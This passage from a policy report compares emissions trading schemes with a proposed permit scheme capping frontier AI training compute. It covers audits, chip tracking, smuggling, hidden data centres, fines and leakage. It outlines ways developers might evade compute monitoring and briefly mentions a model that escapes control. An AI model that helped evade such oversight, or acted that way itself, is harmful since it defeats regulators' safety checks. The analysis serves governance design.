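Permits were cheap because the EU had issued too many. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, each government proposed its own national total. Few had reliable records of past emissions, and companies had a reason to exaggerate theirs to get more free permits. Governments also wanted to protect their own industries. The price halved in April 2006, when the first reports showed that emissions were below the cap.

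| Date | Approximate price per tonne | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | €30 | Companies expected permits to be scarce |
| End of 2007 | Zero | Companies could not keep surplus permits for 2008 |
| 2008 | €30 at its highest | A new phase had begun with a tighter cap |
| Rest of 2008–12 | €8 to €15 | The recession had cut emissions |
| Most of 2013–17 | €5 | Companies held a large surplus |
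| Late 2018 | €20 | The EU had begun to withdraw permits |
| End of 2021 | €80 | Companies expected a tighter cap, and gas was expensive |

From 2008, companies could bank permits for later phases. This kept the price from falling to zero again, but it also carried the surplus forward. Suppose the cap is 100 units a year and a recession cuts emissions to 85 for three years. Companies bank 45 permits. If emissions then recover to 100 and the cap falls to 95, the banked permits can cover the gap for nine years. The actual surplus had reached about 2.1 billion permits by 2013, more than a year's covered emissions, partly because companies had used cheap credits from projects abroad.

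A low price does not prove that a cap has failed. Bayer and Aklin point out that permits are also cheap when companies find easy ways to cut emissions. They argue that many firms invested in cleaner equipment despite low prices because they expected the scheme to last and the price to rise. This would explain why French manufacturers cut emissions in 2005–07, even though permits were worthless by the end of 2007.

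### Taking permits back

The EU first dealt with the surplus by postponing the sale of 900 million permits. In 2019 it added the market stability reserve, which changes the number of permits at auction according to a fixed rule. If companies hold too many permits in total, the EU withholds permits equal to 24% of those holdings from the next year's auctions and puts them in the reserve. If companies hold too few, it releases some from the reserve.

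Suppose companies hold 1.4 billion permits. At a rate of 24%, the reserve takes in 336 million of them over the following year. If nothing else changed, that rate would shrink companies' holdings by more than half in three years. The Commission now proposes a rate of 12%, which would shrink them by only about a third over the same period.

Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled permits in the reserve above a set number. It had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, according to The Brussels Times. That is more than two years of covered emissions at the present rate. The Commission proposed in April 2026 to stop these cancellations. Parliament voted in November to continue them but let the reserve hold 700 million permits instead of 400 million, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

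Cancellation matters because, under a fixed cap, one company's restraint leaves more permits for the others. The same would happen with training permits. In the earlier example, Lab A uses 70 units of compute and Lab B uses 30. If Lab B stopped training because it thought its models were dangerous, Lab A would buy the other 30 units at a lower price, and total compute would stay at 100. If a rule cancelled some of the permits a lab gives up, the lab's restraint would reduce the total.

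The reserve works, but it came more than a decade after the recession that created most of the surplus. A regulator issuing permits for AI training would need such a rule from the start.

### Free permits

At first, the EU gave away nearly all permits. Power companies still raised their prices, because a company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it. When permits sell for €20 a tonne, a coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour gives up €18 for each megawatt-hour it produces. Where coal plants set the market price, customers paid about that much more, and the companies kept the money.

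Most power companies have had to buy their permits since 2013. Companies now buy about 57% of all permits at auction, and the EU gives the rest away, mostly to industries that might otherwise move abroad. *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%* (Silva, 2026) reports that the auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025.

Free permits don't necessarily weaken a cap, but governments find them hard to end. The EU was supposed to stop giving them in 2034 to industries protected by a new tariff on carbon-intensive imports, but the Commission wants to extend them to 2038. Under its proposal, from 2031 companies would have to submit plans for investment in cleaner production, and the EU would reserve a fifth of the free permits for those that had carried out their plans and achieved the promised cuts. A government that gave existing developers free training permits could similarly hold some back until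 they had done the safety work they promised.

### The fight over the cap

The EU lowers the cap each year by a percentage of a fixed baseline, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year until the percentage changes. The rate was 1.7% until 2020 and is now 4.3%. Under current law, the rate will rise to 4.4% in 2028, and the EU would issue its last new permits in 2039.

Opposition has grown as the cap has tightened. In March 2026, ten governments, including those of Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the scheme an existential risk for some industries. Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports that in July the Commission proposed slower cuts of 3.7% a year for 2031–35 and 1.7% for 2036–40. The plan would also let companies use some credits from projects abroad after 2035. The environmental group WWF estimates that the plan would allow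 another 2 billion tonnes of emissions, while a Green member of the European Parliament estimates about 1.4 billion.

The Commission says the plan still fits the EU's target of cutting emissions to 90% below 1990 levels by 2040. But a compromise leaked in November would give industry further concessions, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) reports that the reform survived a key vote on 7 December, though lawmakers still disagree about how quickly industry should pay for its emissions and whether foreign credits should count.

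### American sulphur dioxide

In 1990 Congress created a market in permits for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. It began in 1995 with the dirtiest power plants, and the final cap was about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. Many forecasters expected permits to cost at least several hundred dollars a ton, but in 1996 they sold for less than $100. Power plants cut emissions faster than required, and by 2000 they had saved more than 11 million unused permits for later use.

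Trading was only partly responsible for the low cost. Congress had deregulated railways in 1980, which made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to plants in the Midwest. Using costs in 2002, Chan, Chupp, Cropper and Muller estimated that trading saved about $200 million a year compared with a uniform emissions standard that would have achieved the same total. However, trading also moved pollution from thinly populated western areas to the crowded east, which added more than $2 billion a year in harm to health. The cap on total emissions did not prevent this, just as a cap on total training compute would not limit the size of the largest training run.

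The market later collapsed because of other rules. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that many eastern plants would have to hand in two permits per ton from 2010, and the price of a permit rose above $1,000. A court found in 2008 that the agency had no authority to do this. In 2011 the EPA issued a replacement rule that set limits for each state and did not accept the old permits. By 2012 they sold for less than $1.

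Emissions continued to fall, so the public lost little. But the permits that companies had banked by cutting pollution early lost nearly all their value, which gives firms in any future scheme a reason to distrust banking. Rules for frontier AI are likely to change at least as often, which is another argument for permits that last only a year.

### The Los Angeles price spike

Regulators in the Los Angeles area started a market called RECLAIM in 1994 for nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides, which contribute to smog and fine-particle pollution. They allocated the first permits based on years of high production, so companies had more than they needed for several years. Permits were so cheap that many companies put off buying pollution controls.

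The cap kept falling, and by 2000 it was close to actual emissions. That year California had an electricity crisis, and old gas-fired plants ran far more than usual. Companies couldn't bank permits from earlier years, and new pollution controls take many months to install. The average price of a nitrogen oxide permit rose from about $4,000 a ton in 1999 to about $45,000 in 2000. In 2001 the regulators took the large power plants out of the market and charged them $15,000 for each ton above their allocation.

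RECLAIM still reduced pollution. Fowlie, Holland and Mansur compared its plants with similar Californian plants under ordinary rules and found that emissions fell about 20% more under RECLAIM. But a regulator that starts with a loose cap and then tightens it can expect the same trouble RECLAIM had. Companies do nothing while permits are cheap, and they have a strong case for emergency relief when permits run short. A small stock of extra permits for sale at a high fixed price would have made RECLAIM's price spike less severe.

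### China's limits per unit of output

China opened its national carbon market in 2021 with more than 2,000 power companies and added steel, cement and aluminium producers in 2025. Each power plant receives free permits equal to its output times a benchmark, as in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme for inference. The market therefore started without a fixed total, and the number of permits rises with the economy. If output grows 5% in a year and the regulator lowers the benchmark by 1%, the number of permits grows by about 4%.

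This method, called output-based allocation, also weakens the reason to produce less. Let p be the permit price and e the plant's emissions per megawatt-hour. Each extra megawatt-hour then costs the plant:

p × (e − benchmark)

Suppose permits cost 80 yuan a tonne, a plant emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and the benchmark is 0.8. Under a fixed allocation, another megawatt-hour costs the plant 72 yuan in permits. Under the Chinese rule, it costs 8 yuan because the plant receives free permits for the first 0.8 tonnes. A plant that emits less than the benchmark earns permit income by producing more. The rule therefore rewards efficiency but barely discourages higher output.

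Output-based allocation suits a government that wants cleaner electricity without reducing the supply. It would be a poor choice for training, because developers already have strong reasons to become more efficient and a cap is meant to limit the total. In August 2025 the Chinese government announced that it would set absolute caps in some industries by 2027 and more generally by 2030.

The evidence that Chinese carbon markets reduce emissions comes mainly from regional pilot schemes that started in 2013 and 2014. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues estimate that these pilots cut emissions by 13.1% on average. That figure does not measure how well the national market works.

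### A randomised trial in Surat

Nearly all the evidence so far depends on finding comparable firms outside a scheme. In Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, India, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a randomised trial with the state regulator instead. They took more than 300 plants, mostly textile factories that burn coal and other solid fuels, and randomly assigned about half to a market in permits for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The rest stayed under the old rule, which limits the concentration of particulates in a plant's smoke.

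All the plants installed devices that measured emissions continuously. Trading began in 2019. The regulator gave away 80% of the permits and auctioned the rest, with a minimum and a maximum price. Each plant in the market paid a deposit, from which the regulator could deduct fines if the plant held too few permits.

Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than those outside it, and almost all of them obtained enough permits to cover their emissions. From the plants' bids, the researchers estimated that reaching a given level of emissions cost 11–14% less under the market than under the old rule. The first cap was too loose here as well, but the regulator soon saw this from the monitoring data and lowered it.

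Because the assignment was random, this is the strongest single piece of evidence that an emissions market can work. But it does not show that trading alone caused the improvement, because plants in the market also faced prompt, predictable fines for excess pollution, while the regulator seldom punished the others. Fixed limits for each plant, enforced with the same fines, might also have cut emissions a great deal, though probably at a higher cost.

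### Counting emissions and faking the count

A cap depends on accurate measurement. Large American power plants must measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys continuously and send hourly data to the EPA. If a monitor fails, the EPA fills the gap with a deliberately high figure, and a higher one if the monitor fails often, which gives the plant a good reason to keep it working. A training regulator could treat missing records the same way, by assuming that the chips were training at full speed for the whole gap.

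Most European plants calculate their carbon emissions instead:

emissions = fuel burned × energy per tonne of fuel × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

An accredited verifier checks the result. A company that hands in too few permits pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each missing tonne and still has to supply the missing permits.

Small errors in such a calculation are worth a lot of money. A plant that burns a million tonnes of coal, with 24 gigajoules of energy per tonne and 0.095 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, emits 2.28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it understates the carbon dioxide per gigajoule by 5%, it avoids buying 114,000 permits, which would cost about €9 million at €80 each. In 2022 China's environment ministry named four consulting and testing firms that had helped companies falsify emissions data, in some cases with fake coal samples or altered laboratory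 reports.

Outside audits can be dishonest. Before the Surat trial, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied Gujarat's environmental auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the particulate limit, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited polluted less. Christoph's scheme for training permits relies on independent evaluators, so this result suggests that the regulator should choose and pay them.

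Permits can also attract crime. In 2008 and 2009, traders in Europe charged value-added tax on permits and disappeared without passing it on to the tax authorities. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated the loss at about €5 billion. The fraud did not raise emissions, but it shows that a new market needs financial supervision as well as good monitoring.

### What carries over to training

Emissions trading usually reduces emissions, and at a lower cost than many alternatives. Even a weak carbon cap helped, partly because factories that expect permits to become expensive have a reason to install cleaner equipment now. But AI developers that expect a tighter cap have a reason to train as much as they can beforehand, because they can keep using the finished models. Announcing a tighter cap years ahead, which helps with carbon, could therefore make a race in AI worse.

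A training cap would also need much faster cuts than any emissions market has made. The EU is struggling to defend a cut of 4.4% of its baseline a year, whereas a FLOP cap might have to shrink by about 60% a year just to offset better algorithms. Developers would lose less than it appears, since they could still train equally capable models. But they would probably lobby against every cut, and a cap that depends on a new vote each year would not last long. The law should set the rule for cuts in advance, as the EU does, and let the regulator speed them up.

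Above all, the first cap is likely to be too loose. The EU, Los Angeles and Surat all issued too many permits at first, and the low price of sulphur dioxide permits suggests that Congress could have required deeper cuts. The reasons also apply to AI. Companies know their activity better than the regulator does, they gain by overstating what they need, and governments worry about harming successful industries. Auctions remove the incentive to exaggerate in order to get free permits, but companies would still lobby for a larger total.

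Carbon markets could survive this mistake because climate damage depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide builds up over decades. If the EU allows an extra billion tonnes in one phase, it can make up for most of the harm by allowing a billion fewer in the next. The same is true of AI harms that build up gradually. But if one training run produces a model that escapes control or lets someone build a catastrophic weapon, a tighter cap the following year would not undo the harm. The EU also took three years to replace its first cap. Over that time, at the rate above, better algorithms would let developers under a fixed cap train models that would originally have needed almost 16 times as much compute.

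If the danger is of this sudden kind, it would be safer to start with a cap that is probably too tight and sell more permits once audited figures and safety tests support doing so. The public would lose some useful models in the meantime. However, the regulator could loosen a tight cap at the next quarterly sale, whereas it could not reverse a catastrophe. It could also reduce the chance of setting the cap too tight or too loose by first requiring developers to report their compute for several months, provided that no developer's share of permits depended on what it reported.

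## Could a regulator check how much training each holder does?

A regulator that asked developers to report their compute would need a way to check the reports. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: making sure that known data centres obey the rules, tracking every new chip to a known data centre, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks.

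### Auditing a permit account

Larsen and Dean's November plan would get its audited compute figures from a procedure called verified compute allocation disclosures. A regulator could use the same records to deduct permits from a developer's account.

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets, and entries for inference include the model, the number of tokens and usually the transcript. If an AI agent starts an experiment, the log links the agent to the experiment so an auditor can follow a chain of automated work.

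Next, the company converts the time used on its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. AI systems do part of the sorting and people do the rest. The company also estimates how much of its hardware sat idle, including spares and new racks not yet switched on.

An outside auditor then checks the results, and the company publishes them, perhaps every two weeks. The report gives an estimated error rate and lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects drawn at random from those the company says do not improve capabilities. The chance of drawing a project is proportional to the compute it uses. If one mislabelled project uses 5% of the compute in this group, it has a 79% chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws, compared with 26% for a project that uses 1%.

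For a permit account, the calculation would be:

permits used = chip-hours of capabilities work × FLOP per chip-hour ÷ FLOP per permit

A company with 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If 66% of them go to capabilities work, as in Larsen and Dean's example, 22.2 million need permits. At 25% utilisation, an H100 performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour, so those chip-hours total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If each permit covers 10^25 FLOP, the regulator deducts two permits.

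The company would owe 1.2 permits at 15% utilisation and 2.8 at 35%, so it has a reason to report low utilisation. A regulator could avoid disputes over utilisation by requiring a fixed number of permits per chip-hour. That would favour companies that get more computation out of each chip-hour, but an auditor can check chip-hours much more easily than FLOP.

### How accurate would the audit be?

Larsen and Dean concede that this basic procedure would not stop companies that tried hard to get around a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even against such companies. They published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

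Any such figure also depends on two conditions that Lifland sets out. The compute that auditors can see must be doing what the company claims, and the company must not be using compute they can't see. An auditor could verify every entry in a log without learning about chips missing from it.

An error of 6% of a company's total compute would be serious under a tight cap. A company limited to 15% of its compute could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the law allows. If the error were 6% of the capped amount, the company could be using 15.9%, which a regulator could easily tolerate.

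The result also depends on who the auditors are. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the state's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Stan also reports that METR relied on credits OpenAI had paid for when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. That does not mean METR's findings were wrong, but given the experience with auditors in Gujarat, it would be safer for a permit regulator to pay the auditors itself, from a fee on all developers.

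Larsen and Dean would also attach legal liability to the published figures, at first through the safety plans that California requires and later through companies' financial reports. This should help even without many inspections, because a chief executive who may be liable for a false number has a strong reason to check it. Liability would do less to resolve honest disagreements over what counts as capabilities work.

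### What were the chips doing?

An auditor can check chip-hours against physical evidence, because each chip has a serial number and uses far more electricity when busy than when idle. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts at full load, so if its log shows half the chips idle while the meter shows 10 megawatts, the auditor knows something is wrong.

A regulator can't tell from a meter what a computation was for. Much of reinforcement learning consists of a model generating text, which is also what it does when it serves a customer. A company's coding assistant may help both safety researchers and capabilities researchers. Some customers also have agreements under which the company doesn't keep their text, so an auditor would have no transcript to read.

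A permit scheme allows some training and charges for the amount, so a regulator would have to check how much each holder does. This would be harder than verifying that chips do no training at all, which is all a complete pause requires. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) considers it arguably more technically demanding to verify that training stays below a certain number of FLOP than to verify that there is none.

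Electrical measurements may help with part of the problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current that a chip draws with a reference recording of the work its operator has declared. In tests, the method could tell training from the declared work. But if the reference recording was corrupt, the check could fail without raising an alarm, so somebody the regulator trusts would have to make the recording.

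A safety experiment and a capabilities experiment may use the same model, chips and code, and differ only in what the researchers hope to learn. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests having an AI system review a company's code and report only possible violations. Inspectors would have to make sure the system saw all the code and nobody could fool it. The fixed allowance for safety research suggested earlier would at least limit the effect of mistakes.

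### Checks that do not rely on the company's software

A company writes its own logs, so a regulator would want independent evidence that they are accurate. One method is to rerun a random sample of the logged work and compare the results. If 200 of 10,000 logged pieces of work are false, an auditor who reruns 100 of the 10,000 has an 87% chance of picking at least one false entry. This takes only about 1% of the company's compute. The auditor has to allow for the fact that some AI computations do not give exactly the same result twice.

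*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes hardware that one party could use to check another's training when neither trusts the other. Taps on the data centre's network record what passes between the servers, and a separate, secure set of computers checks the record. The inspecting side receives only a report, in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. Repeated computation and physical monitoring protect the system, so neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment.

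A regulator could also use the chips themselves to enforce the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals for chips that stop working unless their licences are renewed periodically. The regulator could link these licences to permits, so that a developer would receive only the chip-hours it had paid for. But the licence would cover all uses of the chip, not just training, and most chips now in use were not designed to require one.

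None of these methods is ready for a law that starts next year. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, that effort includes building and installing special hardware. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, says the tools cannot be deployed today. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

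A national permit scheme could begin with simpler methods, since a government can enter data centres on its own territory and punish companies that lie. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors at the five largest developers, with access to logs, staff and electricity meters, could probably detect a large violation, but would be much less likely to notice a company that exceeded its limit by a few per cent.

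### Following the chips

A registry would record each AI chip when it leaves the factory and again whenever it changes hands, moves or goes out of use. Governments could set one up because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production as a last resort if tracking failed.

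Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the other 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. At 25% utilisation, a million H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days, though one owner is very unlikely to have all of them.

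A regulator could also know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. The buildings Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the chips. It was looking for large sites and using public information, so a government that could demand records would do much better.

American export controls show how easily chips go missing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which chips pass through several buyers, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

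*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia tried to inspect the chips it sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion of its servers. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified that data centres often keep new computers in boxes for weeks or months, and that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look at all of them. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. It has found no proof that the company smuggled chips, but the Justice Department is investigating. The case gives a permit regulator a reason to inspect idle hardware in person, since chips that a company reports as waiting for installation may no longer be there.

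Estimates of total chip smuggling vary widely. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the whole gap were H100s at about $31,000 each, it would be roughly 100,000 chips, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP in three months. That is an upper estimate for this route, because servers contain other expensive parts and trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

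*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has ended up in China. At about a kilowatt per chip, that would equal 1.5 million H100s. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely together make up almost half of China's AI compute. These figures cover far more than the Malaysian route, so they don't contradict Juniewicz's, but the wide range shows how poorly outsiders can measure the trade.

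Smuggling on this scale is strong evidence against relying on rules that apply mainly at the point of sale, but weaker evidence against a registry, which would require each owner to show inspectors its chips at every inspection. Investigators can also learn a lot about smuggling without a registry. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used government, trade and company records to identify three routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Congress is considering two bills with bipartisan support that would further tighten chip export controls.

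### Finding hidden data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| H100s at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers, unusual for such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
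| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In the analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. This is one study with a small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not test the program on sites that somebody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might be able to hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

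This limit becomes more of a problem as algorithms improve. A run of 10^26 FLOP now needs about 52,000 H100s for three months. If the compute needed for the same capability falls 2.5-fold a year, 10,000 H100s will be enough about 22 months from now, and 1,000 will be enough in a little over four years. For a developer willing to let the run take nine months, 10,000 will be enough about seven months from now. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a 10-megawatt site will hold more computing power than it does today.

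Inspections and chip tracking do not weaken in the same way. An inspector at a known data centre can examine its chips whether a dangerous run needs 50,000 of them or 500, although smaller runs mean more companies to inspect. If tracking worked perfectly from the day a law took effect, the regulator would have to search only for chips that people had hidden beforehand. Those chips would gradually wear out, but better algorithms would make them more useful in the meantime.

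Experiments can be even smaller. Scher cites research finding that developers had worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. At $50 million for 10^25 FLOP, the permits for such an experiment would cost $5,000, so the regulator would lose almost no revenue by ignoring it. But the resulting idea could make every large run more efficient. Researchers usually have to confirm an idea at larger scale, which gives inspectors a better chance of detecting the work.

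### Training at many sites

A developer could also divide a run among several smaller sites. Training normally needs very fast connections between chips, but researchers are finding methods that work with slower ones. A secret project with 50,000 H100s could put 5,000 at each of ten sites, all below the size that satellites find reliably. However, the project would need more buildings, staff and electricity contracts, and inspectors would have to find only one site to start an investigation. If each site has an independent 10% chance of discovery in a year, inspectors have a 65% chance of finding at least one that year.

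Rented chips are easier to monitor. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) concludes that cloud companies could probably detect developers that split or alter their work to avoid regulation. Each cloud company sees only its own customers, though, so the regulator would have to combine several companies' records and work out which customers belong to the same group.

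### How large must the fine be?

Let c be the price of a permit, q the chance that the regulator catches a developer without one, and F the fine for each missing permit. Evasion loses money on average if:

q × F > c

With permits at $50 million and the one-in-five detection rate from the example of Christoph's scheme, the fine has to exceed $250 million per missing permit. If the developer also has to buy the permit after it is caught, as European companies do with emissions permits, a fine above $200 million is enough. Without that extra duty, the minimum fine rises quickly as detection gets worse:

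| Chance of detection | Fine per missing permit | Fine for 20 missing permits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | $2 billion |
| 20% | $250 million | $5 billion |
| 5% | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion | $100 billion |

Large fines can penalize developers who complied if measurements are uncertain. Suppose a developer holds 50 permits and uses exactly that much compute, but the audit overstates its use by 6%. It would appear to be three permits short and face a fine of $750 million. The regulator could ignore differences of up to 6%, but developers would soon treat the margin as extra compute. To offset this, the regulator could issue about 94 permits for every 100 units of compute it was prepared to allow.

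The calculation also assumes that a developer breaks the law only to save the price of a permit. In a race, it may have much more to gain. If 20 unlicensed units raised its chance of a decisive lead by ten percentage points, and the lead was worth $1 trillion, the expected gain would be $100 billion. If the regulator detected one violation in five, the fine would have to exceed $500 billion to deter the developer. Few companies could pay that, and raising a fine beyond what a company can pay doesn't deter it any further. A company that gained a decisive lead might also be too powerful to punish.

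A fine collected afterwards is inadequate if the harm is irreversible. The regulator would have to stop the run before it produced a dangerous model, so the speed of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. A three-month run would span six of Larsen and Dean's two-week reports. If the audit of each report had an independent one-in-five chance of noticing the violation, the chance of detection would be only 49% halfway through the run and 74% by the end. Inspectors would also need legal authority to cut the power without waiting for a court to settle the fine.

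Other penalties could fall on the executives responsible, however rich their company is. Scher expects that a treaty banning some AI research might lead to prison sentences. A regulator could also bar an offending company from buying permits for a year. That would hurt a leading developer more than most fines, but only if inspectors could make sure that it stopped training.

Paying whistleblowers may be the cheapest way to improve detection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. On a $5 billion fine, the same rule would pay at least $500 million. If 50 people knew about an illegal run and each had a 3% chance of reporting it, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them did. Whistleblowing will become less effective as AI systems take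 over research, because fewer people will need to know about a run.

### Secrets and surveillance

The logs that make an audit possible would be valuable to a rival or a foreign spy because they contain training code, lists of datasets and customers' conversations. Even the published descriptions of 30 projects could reveal what a company is working on. A regulator could have auditors examine the logs on the company's premises and take away only totals and suspected violations. The network-tap design has a similar aim. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can verify AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

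Some of the 28 methods Scher lists would intrude on individuals. They include monitoring software on researchers' computers, interviews, undercover operations and lie detectors. Scher doesn't endorse them all, and notes that scientists haven't established that lie detectors work as a screening tool. A government could use the same powers to intimidate critics or learn the plans of a company it disliked, so inspectors should need a warrant to go beyond a company's own facilities and records.

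The case for inspecting the largest developers is still fairly strong. There are few of them, they already log much of their computing to manage it, and an undetected violation could harm everyone else. The case is weaker if the cap has to cover clusters of 100 chips. Inspectors would have to consider 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, most of which have nothing to do with frontier AI, and could still miss a cluster small enough to fit inside a shipping container.

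## Would training move to places without a cap?

A regulator can inspect data centres on its own territory, but a developer can train elsewhere. A national cap on training could leak in three ways:

- A developer moves its own runs to a country without a cap.
- Foreign rivals train more because the cap holds back their competitors.
- Someone trains a model abroad without permits and sells it in the country with the cap.

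Economists measure leakage from a carbon cap as:

leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad ÷ fall in emissions at home

If a cap cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home and causes a rise of 15 tonnes elsewhere, the leakage rate is 15% and the world keeps 85% of the benefit. The same arithmetic works for compute if the danger depends on the total used, but it can badly mislead if the danger comes from the largest run. If a cap cuts training at home by 100 units and one run of 15 units moves abroad, leakage is again 15%, yet the most dangerous model may still be trained.

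### Carbon leaked less than economists expected

Economists have mostly forecast carbon leakage with models of world trade. Branger and Quirion reviewed these forecasts in 2014 and found leakage rates of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. Studies of actual leakage have found much less. If the EU's emissions trading scheme had caused leakage, Europe should have imported more in the industries where permits cost the most. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) examined trade in manufactured goods between 2004 and 2011 and found no evidence of this. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) looked for the first kind of leakage by tracking where multinational companies emitted carbon, and found no sign that they had moved emissions out of Europe.

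Cheap and free permits explain much of this. Making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace emits about two tonnes of carbon dioxide. With permits at €10, a steelmaker that had to buy them all would pay €20 a tonne, or 4% of a steel price of €500. If it received 90% of its permits free, it would pay only €2, and it would lose the free permits if it closed the plant. At €80 a permit and with no free permits, it would pay €160, almost a third of the steel's price. No steelmaker faced costs like that in the years the studies cover.

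Steelworks are also hard to move. They cost billions and last for decades, so a company usually keeps an existing plant open as long as sales cover its running costs. Leakage would first affect where companies build new plants, and a study that ends in 2011 could easily miss that.

The forecasts and the later studies also measure partly different things. In the models, much of the leakage occurs because a cap reduces Europe's demand for coal and oil, which lowers world prices and leads other countries to burn more. A comparison of industries within Europe would not detect this. A tight American cap on compute would have a similar effect, lowering demand for chips and letting foreign developers buy or rent them more cheaply.

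### Europe's border charge

The EU now charges importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser and a few other goods for the carbon that foreign producers emit in making them. It created this charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), to replace free permits as protection against leakage. Roughly, an importer owes:

charge = EU permit price × (emissions from production − free permits a European producer would get) − carbon price paid abroad

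Suppose a tonne of imported steel caused two tonnes of emissions, a European producer would get 1.5 free permits for making the same amount, and each permit costs €80. The importer owes €40, or €30 if the foreign producer has already paid €10 under its own country's carbon price.

CBAM took full effect in January 2026, but importers have not yet had to pay. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The Commission published detailed rules for deducting foreign carbon prices only in November (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Exporters have also struggled to find accredited firms to verify their emissions (Shanghai Metals Market, *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags*). A consultant at EY says European and British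 border charges are already changing the steel trade (Silva, 2026, *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*), but it is too early to say whether CBAM reduces leakage.

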